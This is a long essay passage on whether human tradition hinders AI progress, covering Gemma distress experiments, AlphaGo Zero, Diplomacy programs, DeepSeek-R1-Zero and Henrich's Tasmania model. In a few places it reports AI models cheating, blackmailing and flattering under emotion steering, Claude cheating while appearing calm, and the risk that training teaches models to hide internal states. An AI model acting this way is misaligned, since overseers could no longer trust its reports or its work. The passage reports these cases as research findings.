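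This observation has no rates or comparison group. Danger in the game may have caused both the repetition and the poor reasoning, or the repeated sentences may have crowded out other information. Anthropic's steering experiments are better evidence that an emotion-like state can change a model's behaviour, though they tested cheating, blackmail and flattery, not the quality of reasoning.

Inherited knowledge also slowed Gemini down. In Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard lets the player pass in exchange for a drink from a vending machine, but in a later remake he wants tea. Gemini was playing Pokémon Blue but spent many hours looking for tea, which does not exist in that game. In another run, it was told to act as a new player and disregard its prior knowledge of the game. It then avoided several mistakes of this kind, but Google's researchers think it may also have lost some useful knowledge.

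### Distress in Gemma models

In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) measured how often language models write as if they were in distress. They tested nine models from seven families, including Google's Gemini and its freely downloadable Gemma. Many of the tasks were number puzzles with no solution, and the user rejected every answer and asked the model to try again. Claude Sonnet 4 scored each response for frustration, from 0 (none) to 10 (complete breakdown).

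In eight-turn conversations, more than 70 per cent of runs with the larger Gemma model reached a score of 5 or above. The figure was below 1 per cent for every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families. Gemma's average score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth, and its worst responses broke down into incoherent apologies and crying faces. The Gemini models berated themselves but remained coherent.

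Mikulik and Saunders work at Anthropic, which competes with Google, and Anthropic's model Claude scored the responses. As a check, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini rescored 260 of the responses. Its scores were within one point of Claude's for 78 per cent of those 260.

The difference between families seems to arise after pre-training. Soligo and colleagues gave base and assistant versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo the same unfinished answers to complete. The three base models expressed distress at broadly similar rates. When the unfinished answer was neutral, base Gemma went on to express strong frustration 2 per cent of the time and its assistant version 6 per cent. The assistant versions of Qwen and OLMo never did. All three families could evidently learn expressions of distress from human text, but later training strengthened them in Gemma and weakened them in the other two. The researchers could not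 see the details of Google's training, so they do not know what caused the difference.

### How cheaply training removes distress

Reassuring Gemma helped only partly. Soligo and colleagues told the model that it was naturally calm and that solving a puzzle and proving it impossible were both wins, but 10.5 per cent of its responses in three-turn conversations still scored 5 or more. Training it to imitate 650 calm responses did not work. The retrained model wrote longer answers with more words and fewer numbers, which may have left more room for emotional language.

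They succeeded with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make it more likely to give the preferred one. They trained the model on a single pass through 280 pairs, each with a calm and a frustrated response to the same puzzle. The share of responses that scored 5 or more fell from 35 per cent to 0.3 per cent. The improvement extended to factual questions and requests from ordinary users, although every training example was a number puzzle.

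After this change, Gemma's scores did not fall on tests of competition mathematics, graduate-level science, general reasoning or the understanding of emotions. But those tests consist of separate questions, so they are weak evidence of whether the model still notices when a long project is going wrong. The scores also provide no evidence that distress had been making Gemma less capable, though a model that answers one question at a time has little cause for distress.

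The training was better at preventing distress than at stopping it. When the researchers had the retrained model continue an answer that was already extremely distressed, 38 per cent of its continuations still scored 5 or more. That share was lower than the original assistant's but about the same as the base model's.

Training could also teach a model to hide distress that still affects its behavior. The cases in which Claude cheated while appearing calm show why this would be a problem. Soligo and colleagues found evidence that training had changed Gemma's internal state as well as its outward expression. Training only the layers from the fortieth on did little to reduce distress. Training only layers 30 to 35 worked nearly as well as training all of them, which suggests that the change occurred before the model chose its words.

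The researchers also estimated the emotions in Gemma's middle layers from how strongly those layers favoured words for each emotion. In one frustrated conversation, anger in the original model averaged 0.6 standard deviations above normal by the end of the first turn. When the retrained model processed the same text, neither anger nor sadness rose above 0.2 standard deviations. The method would miss any state unconnected to emotion words. Both research teams warn against simply penalising a model for emotional language. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest adding more examples of people coping well under pressure to the pre-training text.

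### Effects on the growth of machine intelligence

If 280 training examples can nearly eliminate a trait without measurable harm, the trait is not essential, and removing it multiplies the speed of progress. For example, if distress ruins a fifth of a model's research attempts, removing it would let the model complete 100 useful attempts in the time it used to take for 80, a gain of 25%. If the number of useful attempts alone set the pace of progress, capability that had been doubling every ten months would then double every eight, but developers could make this gain only once.

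For most developers the gain would be smaller, since the models outside Google's two families hardly ever showed strong frustration. Desperation that leaves no trace in the text could do more harm, but the steering experiments don't show how often it becomes that strong in ordinary work. It could also slow research, because reviewers who can't tell from a model's reasoning whether it has cheated have to test more of its work themselves, and human review is one of the steps that faster machines don't speed up.

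## Programs trained without human examples: Go, Diplomacy and mathematics

Soligo and colleagues removed distress from a model that had already learned it from human text. Other researchers have left human examples out of all of training, or only its later stages, and their results bear on the "tradition" in Bishop's list. If tradition is a burden, a program that never learned it should overtake one that did. This happened in Go. In Diplomacy, a board game of alliances, a program trained without human examples did badly among players with human habits. In mathematics, a language model did not need worked solutions but still needed human text.

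### AlphaGo Zero

Two Go players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and each tries to enclose more of it than the other. Players have passed on opening patterns and proverbs for well over a thousand years. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built a program called AlphaGo that first learned to imitate expert moves and then improved by playing against itself. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one.

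The following year, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced AlphaGo Zero in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. The program began with random moves and learned entirely by self-play, meaning matches against copies of itself. Its training used no human games.

AlphaGo Zero has one neural network. For any board position, the network produces a probability for each possible move and a value between −1 (certain loss) and 1 (certain win). Before each move the program also looks ahead with 1,600 short simulations. In each simulation it follows a line of play from the current position, always choosing the move with the highest

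Q + cP√T/(1 + N).

Q is the average value of the positions the move has led to so far, and P is the network's probability for the move. N is the number of times the search has tried the move, T is the total for all moves in that position, and c is a constant. When the line reaches a position the search has not examined, the network evaluates it, and the program updates Q and N for every move along the line.

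The formula allows the search to favour a move that the network rated as unlikely, if trying it gives good results. Suppose c is 1 and the search has made 100 tries from some position. The network gave a customary move a probability of 60 per cent, and 80 tries of it have averaged 0.50. This move scores 0.50 + 0.6 × 10/81, or about 0.57. The network gave an unusual move a probability of only 5 per cent, but five tries of it have averaged 0.55, so it scores 0.55 + 0.05 × 10/6, or about 0.63. The search therefore tries the unusual move next, and if the results stay good, it will soon be trying that move most of the time.

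The program then plays a move that the search tried often. Both sides continue like this until the game ends, and the rules determine who has won. Training adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

plus a small penalty that stops the network's internal numbers from growing too large. Here z is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not, and v is the value the network gave. For each move, π is its share of the search's tries and p is the network's probability. The first term pulls the network's value towards the actual result. The second pulls its first guess towards the move that the search settled on. The next search then starts from better guesses, which leads to better games and better training data.

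AlphaGo Zero's first training run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games, at about 0.4 seconds a move. A person who played three games a day would need about 4,500 years to play that many. After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee, which had trained for several months. After 72 hours, it beat that version 100 games to 0 under the conditions of the match in Seoul.

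### What the human games had contributed

AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win makes human examples look more harmful than they were, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. Silver and colleagues estimate that each of two changes to the network's design added about 600 points to the program's Elo rating. A player with a lead of only 200 points wins about three games in four.

The researchers made a fairer comparison by training a network of the same design to imitate human moves from amateur games. This network was stronger at first, but the self-taught network defeated it within the first 24 hours of training. The imitation-trained network still predicted professionals' moves more accurately, at 54.3 per cent of positions against 49.0 per cent. But the self-taught network was better at predicting who would win those professional games, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207.

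That experiment compares self-play with pure imitation, but a program can also start with human examples and then improve by self-play, as AlphaGo Master did. Master used the same learning method as AlphaGo Zero and beat top professionals 60–0 in online games, so starting from human examples did not keep it at a human level. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, beat Master 89–11. Master also relied on some hand-designed descriptions of the board, so the human games may not be why it lost. The results suggest that, in Go, human tradition saved a program a few hours of training and may have slightly lowered its final strength.

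AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of the human Go tradition. Within three days it was playing several corner sequences that professionals use, although it later played new variations of its own more often. Human beginners soon learn about ladders, which are chases that can run right across the board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training.

The program also had some human help. Silver and colleagues gave it the rules, a network suited to a grid and the fact that rotating the board makes no difference. They also designed the learning method, drawing on decades of published research, so the program still depended indirectly on human tradition.

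### Self-improvement that slowed down

Silver and Hassabis (2017) write in *AlphaGo Zero* that the method is more powerful than earlier ones because it is "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". The method also resembles a small intelligence explosion, since each improvement in the program improves the games it learns from. Fear, boredom and reverence for old masters did not slow the program down.

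AlphaGo Zero's progress nevertheless slowed. In the 40-day run, it passed the version that beat Lee within about three days, but took about three weeks to reach the level of Master, which was rated 1,119 Elo points above that version. After nearly three more weeks, it finished 327 points above Master.

AlphaGo Zero shows that a program can be free of human tradition, learn from its own improved work and still progress more and more slowly. This doesn't mean that AI research would slow in the same way, because a game has a best possible standard of play and an Elo rating doesn't measure a quantity of intelligence that can double. AlphaGo Zero also improved only its play, while a machine that did AI research might change its learning method or enlarge its network.

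### How human play changed afterwards

If tradition had limited how people played Go, their play should have improved once machines showed them alternatives. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The researchers judged each move with KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any person. If KataGo's best move had a 60 per cent chance of winning and the human move had a 57 per cent chance, the human move scored 97 out of 100.

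The quality of play hardly changed for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence not found in earlier games in their records. Before superhuman programs arrived, these new moves scored 0.61 points lower than other moves, adjusted for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, other moves improved by 0.60 points and new moves by 1.11, so the gap shrank to 0.09.

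These figures support the idea that tradition had narrowed the search, but they also suggest why players followed tradition. Before 2016, professionals who departed from known lines of play usually put themselves at a slight disadvantage. That disadvantage nearly disappeared only when players could study with a program that identified which departures were sound.

To test whether players had simply memorized the machines' moves, Shin and colleagues looked only at the 60 per cent or so of moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and found a similar improvement. Moves after the twentieth also improved, and by that point 99 per cent of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before. A natural experiment, described in *Computers and chess masters*, gives better evidence that AI caused the improvement. Go players in the Korean army had no access to the new programs and did not improve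 significantly, while their peers with access did. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear whether the programs helped by encouraging novelty.

*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) gives an example of how tradition can narrow the options. In 1996 the great player Go Seigen criticized an eighth move that had become popular and had a respectable record of wins. The move vanished from professional play soon afterwards.

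Beheim also shows that the effect of AI had limits. He studied the first two moves of 118,348 games played between 1600 and 2024. The mix of openings changed sharply in 2018, but the pace of change soon fell back to its earlier level. Japanese professionals had changed openings much more in the 1930s, without computers. The two studies are compatible because Shin and colleagues followed the first 60 moves of each game, and broad openings changed less than many of the details after AI arrived.

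The Chinese champion Ke Jie reacted more strongly, saying that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go", in remarks quoted in *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*. This was too harsh, since about 40 per cent of the human moves that Shin and colleagues examined were the ones KataGo would have chosen.

### Why self-play is safer with two players

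Go is a two-player zero-sum game, which means that one player wins exactly what the other loses. In such a game, a program that learns only by playing against itself can in principle find a strategy that no opponent can exploit, even a person whose style was absent from its training.

The reason is a theorem that John von Neumann proved in 1928. Let u(x, y) be the first player's average winnings when she uses strategy x and her opponent uses y. A strategy may include random choices, as bluffing does in poker. Then, for any such game with finitely many strategies,

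max over x of min over y of u(x, y) = min over y of max over x of u(x, y) = v.

The left-hand side is the most the first player can guarantee herself, and the right-hand side is the lowest payoff the second player can hold her to. Because the two are equal, the first player has a strategy that gets her at least v, and the second has one that holds her to at most v, whatever the other does. A pair of such strategies is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

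A game may have several equilibria, but in a two-player zero-sum game it doesn't matter which one a program finds. Suppose the program trains alone and learns a strategy from one equilibrium, then plays a stranger who has learned a strategy from another. The program's strategy still guarantees it at least v, the value of the game, because the guarantee holds against any opponent.

This no longer works when players have something to gain from each other. Imagine two driving programs that practise together on an empty island and learn to keep left. They have found an equilibrium, because neither could do better by switching sides alone. If one of them then drives in France, it will crash, however well it handles the car, because it couldn't have learned on the island which side the French use.

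In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power, and a player wins by holding 18 of the map's 34 supply centres. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time, and a unit often needs another's support to advance. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) explains that the game's design prevents anyone from winning without help. The seven players compete for a fixed prize, but any two can both gain at the expense of the others. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk, so they have to propose and recognize alliances through their moves.

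### Diplomacy from scratch

*No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier Diplomacy program that first learned from more than 150,000 human games. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA without any human games.

This was difficult because a player often has more than 10^20 possible combinations of orders in a single turn, far too many to try. In one position that Bakhtin and colleagues show, France is doing well, but Austria has exactly two combinations that would dislodge a French unit. Choosing at random would find one of them about once in a million tries. DORA instead starts with combinations that its network rates highly, makes small changes to the orders of neighbouring units, and keeps a change if it does better against the other players' expected moves.

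Bakhtin and colleagues first tested the method on a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, where DORA achieved superhuman play. An idealized form of their training provably reaches an equilibrium in such two-player games. The full game has the same map and rules for moving units, but it has seven players, and the training is no longer guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

The results in the full game depended on the other players. One program trained on human games did extremely badly against six copies of DORA, but a single copy of DORA also did worse than the six programs trained on human games that it played against. If DORA had simply been weak, the program trained on human games should have beaten the six copies of it. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that self-play had probably led DORA to an equilibrium that didn't fit human play, as with the drivers who learned to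 keep left.

Human tradition therefore has a different role in Diplomacy than in Go. A professional Go player's favourite corner sequence reflects a belief about which moves are good, and a stronger player can prove that belief wrong. In Diplomacy, the ways people signal an alliance are partly arbitrary, like which side of the road they drive on, and they work because other players share them. A program that has never learned these signals lacks information about its situation, however well it reasons.

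### A penalty for unfamiliar play

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), by Bakhtin and other researchers at Meta, describes Diplodocus, a program trained on both human games and self-play. The researchers first trained a network to imitate people, then improved the program through self-play, with a penalty for straying from the imitation network's play.

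The penalty works as follows. Let Q(a) be the expected score from an action a, τ(a) the probability that a person would choose it, and π(a) the probability that the program chooses it. The program tries to make

Σ π(a)Q(a) − λ Σ π(a) log(π(a)/τ(a))

as large as possible. The first sum is its expected score. The second, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the program plays exactly like a person and grows as the two differ. The number λ sets how much the difference matters. For fixed values of Q, the best choice is

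π(a) proportional to τ(a)e^(Q(a)/λ).

The program starts from human habits and shifts towards actions with better results. Suppose people choose a customary order 90 per cent of the time and a surprising one 10 per cent. The customary order has an expected score of 0.30 and the surprising one 0.40.

| λ | Customary order | Surprising order |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely large | 90% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 77% | 23% |
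| 0.05 | 55% | 45% |
| 0.01 | less than 0.1% | more than 99.9% |

With a small λ, the program follows custom unless another move is clearly better. It predicts how the other players will respond by assuming that they also behave in a partly human way. Diplodocus allowed for players with different values of λ, since some people follow habit more than others.

The researchers entered two versions in a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Both versions had higher average scores than every other participant who played more than two games, and they ranked first and third by Elo rating.

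Self-play alone had produced a program that fitted in badly with human-style players, and imitation alone had produced weaker programs. The penalty for unfamiliar play looks like the sort of burden Bishop described, because it discourages the program from choosing the moves its own calculations favour, but it helped the program when it played with people. That advantage lasts only while most of the players are people or programs with human habits, since seven copies of DORA would not need human conventions to play each other.

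### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1-Zero, a model that learned to solve mathematical problems without seeing worked human solutions during its reinforcement learning. Developers usually fine-tune a language model on examples of good answers before this stage. DeepSeek skipped that step and rewarded the model only for reaching the correct final answer and using the required format. For mathematics, a program checked the model's answer against the known one, so nobody had to judge the reasoning.

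DeepSeek scored each answer against its group's average, as it did for R1. If four of the 16 answers to a question are right, and right answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The training signal for each answer is its reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation, which gives +1.73 for a right answer and −0.58 for a wrong one. Training makes the reasoning that led to the right answers more likely, even if no person would have written it.

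DeepSeek tested the model on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a 30-problem competition for strong secondary-school students. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) gives DeepSeek's original result, a rise from 15.6 per cent before this training to 71.0 per cent after it. The score reached 86.7 per cent when the model answered each problem many times and DeepSeek counted the most common answer. The version of DeepSeek's paper published in *Nature* in September 2025 puts the score for single answers at 77.9 per cent.

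The answers also became longer during training. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that the model began to go back over what it had written, often after a phrase such as "wait". DeepSeek had not shown it examples of this during the reinforcement learning.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, especially English and Chinese. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) traces the mixing to the base model, which had learned from text in several languages. The reward did not depend on how readable the reasoning was, so training did nothing to keep the model to one language.

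For R1, the version meant for general use, DeepSeek therefore brought human examples back. It began with thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style, and added a reward for staying in one language. It later trained the model on about 800,000 more examples, which covered writing and other tasks as well as reasoning, and on human preferences. DeepSeek reported that the language reward slightly lowered the model's performance, but kept it so that people could read the model's reasoning.

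### The human text underneath

Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which had no prior training, R1-Zero started from a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, that had already learned to predict 14.8 trillion tokens of mostly human text, including a great deal of mathematics. DeepSeek acknowledged that some web pages in that text contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may also have been trained on machine-written reasoning. People also wrote the problems used in R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, although nobody gave it solutions during that stage.

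AlphaGo Zero could learn from its first game of Go because one player wins even when both play at random. In mathematics, by contrast, a network that produced random characters would almost never write a correct answer in the required format. If all 16 answers in a group are wrong, their scores all equal the group average and the training signal is zero. Even if the model could solve a problem once in a million attempts, only about one group in 62,500 would contain a correct answer.

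Human text raised the chance of success enough for training to begin. It is therefore nearly essential to R1-Zero's method, though not necessarily to all machine mathematics. A developer could perhaps start with problems so easy that random attempts sometimes succeed, and then make them harder, but nobody has taken a model from random characters to competition mathematics this way.

### New abilities or sharper ones

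In April 2025 Yang Yue of Tsinghua University and colleagues questioned whether this kind of training teaches a model anything new. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better when given a single attempt at each problem, but with hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and often solved more of the problems. Training seemed to make the models reliable at things they could already do occasionally, while reducing the variety of approaches they tried.

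The arithmetic explains how both results can hold. If a model solves a problem with probability p, its chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A base model with a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Raising the chance per attempt to 80 per cent would make the model far more useful, but the model could already solve the problem with enough attempts.

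Other researchers objected that bad reasoning can produce a right answer. Every answer in the American competition is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64 per cent chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues had checked some of the reasoning by hand and found some valid solutions. In June 2025, however, a team that included researchers at Microsoft counted only answers with sound reasoning and found that the trained model kept its advantage even with many attempts.

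Researchers at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer than usual, on logic puzzles and science as well as mathematics and code. The trained model solved some puzzles that the original failed no matter how many attempts it had. This is the best evidence that such training can give a model new abilities, although the original had already learned from R1's answers. Researchers at the University of Washington found evidence to the contrary when they rewarded one of Alibaba's Qwen models at random. Its score on a set of mathematics problems rose by 21 percentage points, compared with 29 when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so much of the gain must have come from skills the model already had. Other families of models mostly did not improve with random rewards.

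A controlled experiment at Carnegie Mellon University, released in December 2025, suggests when each side is right. The researchers built artificial problems so that they knew exactly what their models had seen in pre-training. Reinforcement learning added abilities when pre-training had covered the basic ingredients and the problems were slightly beyond what the model could already do. Otherwise it mainly sharpened abilities the model already had. At the start of 2026 this answer had the best support, but the evidence came from small models. Outsiders cannot run the same test on the leading commercial models because they don't know what text those models learned from.

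How far such training can go depends partly on whether it adds abilities or only sharpens existing ones. If it only sharpens them, a model can at most become reliable at everything its base model can do with luck, and further progress needs a better base model. If it adds abilities at the edge of what the model can do, each round could extend that edge and make harder problems useful for training. This could continue for a long time, but showing that progress accelerates would still require an argument about the speed of each round.

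### The "era of experience"

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, expect such methods to spread well beyond games and mathematics. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that AI systems have nearly used up the human data that can still improve them, and that the next systems will learn mostly from the results of their own actions.

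Silver and Sutton make the strongest modern case for regarding tradition as a burden. They point out that a system trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. A system that only imitates people, or that gets its rewards from people who judge its plans in advance, cannot discover a strategy that those people undervalue. Silver and Sutton therefore want rewards to come from measured results. For instance, a system that helps someone learn Spanish could learn from exam results instead of a teacher's opinion of the lesson plan.

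Silver and Sutton overstate the case when they write that training centred on human data means that "agents cannot go beyond existing human knowledge". AlphaGo Master started with human games and still beat the best professionals. Their own main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached the silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated a hundred million more. Human examples limit a system that can test alternatives much less than one that can only copy them.

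Testing requires a result that a person or program can check. Go has rules for scoring, and AlphaProof used software that accepts only valid proofs. A computer can compare a competition answer with the official one, but R1-Zero's reward did not measure whether the reasoning behind the answer was sound. In AI research, a program can measure whether a new method trains a model faster on a given test. It is harder to measure whether a research question was worth asking, which may only become clear years later. Silver and Sutton suggest combining many measurements according to what a user wants, and correcting the combination when the user is dissatisfied. This may well work, but it brings back human judgement.

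Learning by trial also depends on how quickly trials finish. AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games in three days because a computer can simulate Go perfectly. If each of 4.9 million trials took a week and a laboratory could run 1,000 at once, the trials would take 94 years. A better learner would need fewer trials, and Silver and Sutton hope that systems will learn to predict the results of many actions without carrying them out. But they acknowledge that earlier programs trained in simulators did not progress to open-ended problems in the real world, and write that slow experiments, such as drug trials, may provide "a natural brake" on AI self-improvement. Loosemore and Goertzel hoped that clever researchers would find ways round most such delays.

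In Diplomacy, results depend on other people. Silver and Sutton count human reactions as part of a system's experience, so a program could in principle learn human customs by playing against people and seeing what worked. But millions of these games would take a very long time to arrange, even if every player were willing to finish one in an hour. Records of past games between people supply much of the same information at once, which is why Diplodocus learned from them first.

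## The lost tools of Tasmania and the growth of shared knowledge

A program can learn Go without the human tradition because it can play millions of games and check who wins each one. People learned most of what they know more slowly. They took many generations to work out how to build canoes or make poisonous plants safe to eat, and hardly anyone could have done it alone. If human intelligence depends mainly on this kind of cumulative culture, a machine that lacked it would start far behind people.

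To support this view, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued that Tasmanians lost some of their technology after losing contact with their neighbours.

### Tools that disappeared

People walked to Tasmania from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, rising seas flooded the land bridge and cut them off. Henrich writes in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004) that when Europeans arrived, Aboriginal Tasmanians had a toolkit of only about 24 items. People on the other side of the strait, 200 kilometres away, had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, fishing nets and spear-throwers.

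Some of the difference seems to have come from losses. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappear from the record about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones disappear at around the same time, although one archaeologist thinks the fish bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals. Meanwhile, stone tools improved slightly.

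The cold climate does not explain this well. The Ona and Yahgan peoples of Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, lived in a colder place with similar food, yet they used nets, barbed spears and bows. They made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps with seven tools. Henrich argues that the important difference was their continued contact with larger groups to the north.

### Henrich's model

Henrich imagines a generation of N learners who all copy the most skilled person, such as the best net-maker. Learners typically fall short of that person by an amount a. Their results also vary, with a spread of b, because they misunderstand different things and a few hit on improvements.

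He assumes that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that statisticians often use for extreme values. If the teacher's skill is z, the best of the N learners will on average reach

z − a + b(0.577 + ln N),

where ln is the natural logarithm. That learner becomes the next generation's teacher. The average skill of the population therefore changes in each generation by

−a + b(0.577 + ln N).

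Copying errors pull skill down, while a larger group has more chances of producing an exceptional learner. Setting the change to zero gives the number of learners that a skill needs in order to survive:

N* = e^(a/b − 0.577).

Henrich estimates that Tasmania had about 800 learners for a typical skill. He starts from a population of 4,000, then leaves out children, older people and whichever sex did not practise the skill. The table compares a pool of 800 learners with one of 4,000.

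| a/b | Learners needed | Change per generation with 4,000 | Change with 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (easier skill) | 83 | +3.9b | +2.3b |
| 8 | about 1,700 | +0.9b | −0.7b |
| 9 (harder skill) | about 4,550 | −0.1b | −1.7b |

A smaller pool can therefore keep improving its easy skills while it loses hard ones, which would explain why Tasmanian stone tools got better as bone tools disappeared. The threshold rises steeply with difficulty, by a factor of about 2.7 for each extra point of a/b. But the numbers are only illustrative, because Henrich did not measure a or b for any real tool. He hoped that experimental archaeologists would.

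### Objections to the Tasmanian case

In *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill*, Read (2006) objects that the Tasmanians' tools were good enough for their work. If they changed how they got their food, they may have dropped some skills because they no longer needed them.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, argue that bone points are the only artefact Tasmanians clearly stopped making. These were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, waterproof shelters and bark canoes, which took more skill. Vaesen and colleagues call the canoes seaworthy, but Henrich calls them crude.

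This objection is serious because the model predicts that people lose their hardest skills first. Many of the other tools on Henrich's list may never have existed in Tasmania. He answers that it would be just as puzzling if Tasmanians had never developed them, given what people in similar places used. That is a reasonable point, but the absence of a tool is evidence of decline only if Tasmanians once had it.

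Vaesen and colleagues also object that the model depends on everyone copying the most skilled person. In small societies, children often learn mainly from their parents. In simulations where people learned only from a parent, or copied whatever was most common, a larger population did not produce greater skill.

Henrich had allowed for learning from parents in 2004. If people copy the best person a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise, the whole expression is multiplied by p, so skill changes more slowly, but the threshold stays the same unless p is zero. In *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models*, Henrich (2006) adds that assuming perfect access to the best teacher works against his own conclusion, because learners who can reach only a few nearby experts effectively belong to a smaller pool. A later reply by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, *Understanding cumulative cultural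 evolution*, cites evidence that people in small societies first learn from their parents and then update from more successful people. Henrich has the stronger argument on this point.

The evidence from other societies is less favourable to him. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside another possible cause of complex technology, such as environmental risk. Two of the eight found a link with population size. Henrich and colleagues reply that these studies counted the people in each group, whereas the theory concerns everyone who shares information, including neighbouring groups. The distinction is fair, but it makes the theory hard to test until someone measures contact between groups. Henrich and colleagues leave the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper and write that "little hinges on this single example".

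### Larger groups in the laboratory

Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can set the size of a group. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues at the University of Montpellier had students play a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. There were 366 students, all male, according to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*. The students saw how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net, then made their own and could learn from other members of their group. Larger groups lost less of the original knowledge, improved the designs more often and were more likely to keep making both tools.

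Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups did worse. The result depends largely on how success is measured. The best of 16 people will usually beat the best of two even if nobody learns from anyone else, so a group's best tool is a poor measure of how well its members learn.

Another experiment that year, by Michael Muthukrishna, Henrich and colleagues, kept the number of people the same but varied how many teachers each had. Students used unfamiliar software to reproduce an image, then left instructions for the next "generation". Some received advice from one predecessor and others from five. After ten generations, the worst student with five teachers did better than the best with one. Nature reported both experiments as evidence that larger groups maintain and improve knowledge better. The second supports Henrich's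 mechanism more strongly, although an hour at a computer is very different from years of learning a craft.

### When people copy too much

Tradition can also preserve steps that do nothing. In 2005 the psychologists Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and three- and four-year-old children how to get a reward out of a box. The demonstrator first pushed a stick into a hole in the top, where a barrier kept it from reaching the reward, and then got the reward through another opening. Both species copied the useless step when the box was opaque. When it was transparent, the chimpanzees mostly skipped that step, but the children kept copying it.

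The chimpanzees were more efficient at this task, but people often can't see why a step matters, and in those cases copying everything is safer. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), Henrich describes how Tukanoan people in the Amazon prepare bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. They grate and wash it, and leave part of it for two days before baking. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, so a sensible cook might decide that the other steps are a waste of time. The remaining cyanide could then poison her family over several years.

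People can also copy each other so readily that they stop exploring. Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, asked groups to find a cure for an imaginary virus. According to Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?*, 144 students worked in groups of six, combining six ingredients. The best cures required two intermediate discoveries, A and B.

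In some groups everyone could see everyone else's results, while in others people saw only part of their group's work. No fully connected group found the most complex cures. ASU News' *The pitfalls of knowing more* (2016) reports a 58 per cent success rate for partially connected groups.

Suppose one member of a fully connected group discovers A. The others copy it because it works, and nobody is left looking for B. If the group splits into two halves, and each is equally likely to settle on A or B, half of all such groups will have both. The two halves still need enough contact to combine their discoveries, so complete isolation would not work either. Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018) found in *Divide and conquer* that an intermediate amount of separation produced the most accumulated knowledge.

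### Chollet's argument

In November 2017 François Chollet, who created the neural-network software Keras, used the importance of culture to argue against an intelligence explosion. In his essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, he wrote, "A smart human raised in the jungle is but a hairless ape." He argued that an individual brain supplies only a small part of human problem-solving, and that most of it comes from language, books, mathematics, computers and other people.

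Chollet inferred that no individual, human or machine, could set off an intelligence explosion. Nobody can build a human-level AI alone. Civilisation may eventually build one, after the work of countless people over a very long time, but that AI, like any person, could not build its successor by itself. It would contribute to civilisation, which already improves its own tools. If one part of this system improved quickly, other parts would become bottlenecks, which he thought was why science had advanced at a roughly steady pace.

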